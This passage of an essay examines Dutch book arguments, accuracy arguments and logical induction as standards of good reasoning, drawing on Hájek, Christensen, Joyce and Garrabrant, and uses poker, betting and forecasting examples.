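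A bookmaker who finds the bets might still take the wrong side of them. Suppose someone prices a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 50 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't at 60 cents. A bookmaker who buys both tickets from that person, instead of selling them, gives the person a sure gain of 10 cents. Hájek calls the argument from such gains a "Czech Book" argument, since it seems to support incoherence as strongly as the Dutch book argument counts against it.

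His answer is that people should also accept bets at better than fair prices. A coherent person with prices of 40 and 60 cents will buy the two tickets for 35 and 55, for a certain gain of 10 cents. Everyone can then make sure gains, but only incoherent people can suffer a sure loss from bets that each look fair or better to them. The problem hardly arises in poker, because an opponent who wants to win won't knowingly choose the losing side.

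Defenders of the Dutch book argument have a more general reply, which is that the fault lies in the inconsistency behind the loss and not in the loss itself. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, following Ramsey, treats the loss as a dramatic way to display that inconsistency. Suppose someone values a ticket on Ann winning an election at 30 cents, a ticket on Bob at 30 cents, and a ticket on "Ann or Bob" at 70 cents. The first two tickets together pay exactly what the third pays, so valuing them at 60 cents and the third at 70 is inconsistent, whether or not anybody trades.

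According to the encyclopedia, this reading doesn't cover every case. A person who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof might be 90% sure of it. That is incoherent if the laws of probability require certainty about every theorem, even though the person has put only one value on one ticket. Logical induction mainly concerns this kind of uncertainty, so Skyrms's defence is weakest in the cases that matter most for logical induction.

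In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) objects that Skyrms's reading puts the fault in a person's preferences when it should be in their beliefs. He imagines beings who have beliefs but no preferences. If they thought P more likely than "P or Q", their beliefs would be faulty even though they would never want to bet.

Christensen suggests instead that beliefs "sanction" certain odds as fair. Someone who is two-thirds sure of P has a belief that sanctions a bet at 2:1, even if they have good reasons to decline it. If a set of beliefs sanctions odds that anyone can show in advance to guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the beliefs. He offers this as intuitive support, not a "knock-down proof".

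The bus passenger example is a problem here too, because beliefs might sanction each of two bets without sanctioning both together. In 2004 Christensen limited the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. The encyclopedia replies that the fault might then lie in the combination of the agents' beliefs and preferences.

Christensen's version seems the most promising one for beliefs, but poker doesn't support it. A losing poker strategy is bad because it loses chips, and the loss isn't a sign of some further fault. The programs' success shows that an equilibrium strategy protects a player's money, which has no bearing on whether beliefs sanction odds.

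Logical induction faces an extra objection because a trader can exploit a market only over an endless series of bets. Hájek describes a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can safely eat any finite number of them, and each piece is worth taking whatever else she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that a rational person can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book.

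The puzzle is less damaging to logical induction than it looks, because Eve is better off after any finite number of pieces and is harmed only if she takes infinitely many. By contrast, a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever loses $500 by day 1,000 to a trader who buys one share a day.

### Coherent beliefs that are badly wrong

Coherent beliefs can be completely false, so a critic may say that coherence has little to do with accuracy, which is what people want from beliefs.

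James Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) connects the two without any bets. Correcting the contradictory forecasts of rain and no rain reduced their total squared error whatever the weather, and Joyce argued that something similar is always possible. For every incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. Suppose someone gives P a probability of 60% and "P or Q" only 50%. Moving both to 55% reduces the total squared error in every case:

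| What is true | Error with 60% and 50% | Error with 55% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.41 | 0.405 |
| Q but not P | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| Neither | 0.61 | 0.605 |

The result depends on how one measures error. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election. A person who assigns each a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whoever wins. A person who assigns each a probability of zero has a total of 1, which is lower even though those beliefs are incoherent. If the errors are squared before they are added, the coherent person does better, with a total of 2/3 compared with 1 for the incoherent person.

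The absolute error of a forecast equals the loss to the opponent who knows the answer, so both reward a person who is 70% confident for claiming to be certain. This is a good reason to prefer squared error, under which that person's best forecast is 70%.

Accuracy arguments support coherence without relying on bookmakers, but they don't rule out coherent beliefs that are false. If P is true, a person who gives it a 1% probability is badly wrong. But no other forecast would have been more accurate both if P is true and if it is false, so the person has to learn more about P to improve.

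Philosophers have also used bets to defend a rule for learning, called conditionalisation. In Christensen's example, someone thinks there is a 70% chance of red wine at dinner, and a 90% chance if the main course is sausages. Under the rule, if they learn only that there will be sausages, they should raise their 70% to 90%.

Suppose the chance of sausages is 50%, and the person plans to move only to 80%. A bookmaker sells the person a ticket on red wine for 90 cents, with a refund if there are no sausages. The bookmaker also sells the person a 5-cent ticket that pays 10 cents if there are sausages. If sausages arrive, the bookmaker buys back the wine ticket for 80 cents, making 10 cents, but loses 5 cents on the sausage ticket. If they don't, the bookmaker refunds the wine ticket and keeps the 5 cents from the sausage ticket. The profit is 5 cents either way.

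Christensen doubts that this reveals an inconsistency, because the bets depend on beliefs at two different times, and people may reasonably change their minds. He finds the rule much more plausible than this argument for it.

Logical induction uses bets over time too, but it doesn't prescribe a response to each piece of news. Its criterion does rule out some coherent but badly wrong beliefs, if they are about statements that proofs eventually settle. A market that meets the criterion can't keep assigning probability 1 to a claim about arithmetic after a proof has refuted it.

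### Possibilities that nobody has listed

A poker player can list every hand an opponent might hold, but a scientist can't list every theory that might be true. Standard accounts of probability assume a complete list of possibilities from the start.

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss this as "the problem of old evidence". Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's equations long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and scientists took the old observations as strong evidence for the new theory. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, who updates by conditionalisation and considers every hypothesis from the beginning, would never encounter a new theory that old evidence could support.

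Logical inductors solve part of this problem. New traders join the market every day and can find patterns in old data that earlier traders missed. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical inductors "invent" theories only by trying every efficient method of detecting patterns. The language is also fixed, so a market limited to statements about the positions of planets might learn to predict Mercury's orbit but could never assign a probability to a statement about curved space.

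Logical induction can therefore handle patterns that nobody has yet thought of, but it assumes that every relevant concept is already known. Neither problem arises in poker, because the rules contain all the concepts a player needs.

The betting argument for conditionalisation has a related weakness. Gallow (2019) points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* that the theorems behind such arguments require substantial assumptions about what evidence might arrive. In the dinner example, the bookmaker's profit is certain only if the person learns only whether there will be sausages. If the person might also hear that the host has just opened a bottle of red, the price of the wine ticket could rise to a dollar, and the bookmaker would lose money by buying it back.

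### Bets that nobody can settle

Hájek lists unverifiable claims among the cases where betting prices don't match beliefs. For example, someone might think there is a 30% chance that Julius Caesar sneezed on his thirtieth birthday. A ticket that pays a dollar if he sneezed is worth nothing, and so is a ticket that pays a dollar if he didn't, because nobody will ever be able to establish which one should pay out. The two prices add up to zero, when coherent prices would add up to a dollar, but a trader who bought both tickets could never collect that dollar.

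Logical induction counts gains on shares in statements that the axioms never decide, even though nobody can collect those gains. The case for it therefore depends on something like Christensen's reading of betting losses, at least for these statements. The results about them are evidence of good reasoning if a gain that no trader can collect still reveals a fault in the prices. Otherwise they lose most of their support, though the results about provable statements are unaffected.

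### Beliefs and actions that change the outcome

Placing a bet can change the probability of an event being bet on. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, while knowing that she hates him betting on politics. Once he has bet on Labour, a bet on her good mood looks much worse.

Logical induction handles one difficult case of this kind, a statement about its own price, by requiring traders' orders to vary continuously with prices. But a belief can affect the world in other ways. Suppose a student's chance of passing an exam always equals her confidence that she will pass. No bettor can expect to profit from her forecast, whether she is 20% confident and passes one exam in five or 90% confident and passes nine in ten. Both beliefs are accurate and unexploitable, so neither standard gives her a reason to prefer the second, although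 she would rather pass.

A further problem is that people often see only the results of the actions they choose. Suppose a machine has two levers, and the left one pays 50 cents per pull while the right one pays 80. A player believes that the right lever pays only 30 cents, so never pulls it. Nobody can win a bet on what the right lever would have paid, because nobody finds out. Bettors therefore can't exploit the player's false belief, even though it makes the player earn 30 cents less on every pull.

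Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related theory that does cover decisions, for agents that can't work out every logical consequence of what they know. Roughly, it requires an agent to test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow the ones that deliver the high rewards they promise. With the two levers, one hypothesis might recommend the right lever and promise 80 cents. The agent tests it, finds that the lever pays what was promised, and starts to follow the hypothesis, whereas one that promised $5 would fail the test.

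An agent can test the right lever less and less often. If it tried that lever only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would run 11 tests in the first 1,024 days. If the lever really paid only 30 cents, these tests would cost $2.20 in total. The total would keep growing, but the average cost per day would shrink towards zero.

It makes sense to require repeated testing only if the agent can survive its mistakes. A poker player who loses a hand can play another, but someone who tests whether a mushroom is poisonous by eating it may die.

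The theory also allows for other agents in the environment that predict the agent's choices, as in a game. For this case, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a type of result showing that many different patterns of behaviour can be stable when players interact repeatedly. So even a standard that covers actions may not determine which of many outcomes rational agents will reach. Two-player poker doesn't have this problem, because the value of the game is the same at every equilibrium.

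### A portion of good reasoning

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" with limited powers of deduction. Their longer paper lists 17 properties that such a reasoner might have, and logical inductors have 12 of them. Many of the 17 come from earlier work, some of it from the 1950s and 1960s, so the list was probably not tailored to the criterion.

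Logical inductors have not been shown to meet the other five. One is practical efficiency, and another is directing thought towards questions that matter for a decision. For example, there is no obvious way to make a logical inductor concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. It is also unclear how well logical inductors use old evidence, or how sensibly they answer questions such as what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false.

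The remaining property is that a reasoner should approach certainty in a general claim as it sees more and more examples and no exceptions. Logical inductors lack this property, but so does every computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit. Its absence is therefore no reason to prefer another computable method.

The theory lacks useful estimates of running time, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that it also puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can achieve. Someone choosing between two real reasoning methods would want both the estimates and the limit.

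### When the world is not an opponent

Preparing for the worst makes sense in poker because the opponent is trying to bring it about, but no opponent chooses the weather. Suppose carrying an umbrella for a day is as bad as losing $1, and getting wet without one is as bad as losing $5. Someone who wants to minimize their worst possible daily loss carries the umbrella every day and loses $1 a day. If it rains on 10% of days, someone who never carries it loses an average of only 50 cents a day.

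Unexploitable beliefs do not require this kind of pessimism. Where it rains on 10% of days, a forecaster who stays calibrated will end up giving rain about a 10% chance, and anyone who relies on those forecasts can leave the umbrella at home. An equilibrium poker strategy, by contrast, never adjusts to a weak opponent.

Protection against betting losses requires extra computation and slows the forecaster's learning. With the method that Perdomo and Recht describe for combining experts, the limit on extra squared error is about 0.35 for two experts and 6.9 for a million. If outcomes only ever follow one of two simple patterns, adding 999,998 experts to guard against other patterns makes the limit about 20 times as large.

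Some people who teach reasoning through poker think its most interesting lessons come from studying other players and exploiting their habits, rather than from memorising equilibrium strategies. They have a good case, because a player who tries to exploit opponents has to judge from limited evidence whether they are timid or reckless, and revise that judgment as hands go by. This is much closer to ordinary reasoning than equilibrium play, which requires no such judgment. The best poker programs mostly don't try to judge their opponents in this way.

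The case for defence is strongest when a player's model of the opponent is poor. In Kuhn's game, a first player who thinks the second player never bluffs can bet with the king, check with any other card and fold if the opponent then bets. If the opponent really never bluffs and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy, this plan wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, while equilibrium play would lose 1/18. But an opponent who recognises the plan will bet after every check and fold to every bet. The first player then loses the ante with the jack or queen and wins only the ante with the king, losing a third of a chip per hand on average.

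Trying to exploit the opponent therefore gains 2/18 of a chip per hand if the player is right and loses 5/18 if the opponent has anticipated the plan. If these are the only two possibilities, the player should be more than 5/7 (about 71%) sure of being right before trying it.

Someone who studies the weather or the digits of π is less exposed to exploitation than a poker player. They may believe in a false pattern, but the digits won't change in response to that belief. Other questions are closer to poker. A used-car dealer knows more about the car than the buyer and chooses which cars to offer. An election doesn't react to one person's private forecast, but a stranger who proposes a bet on it may have picked the question because they know something the forecaster doesn't.
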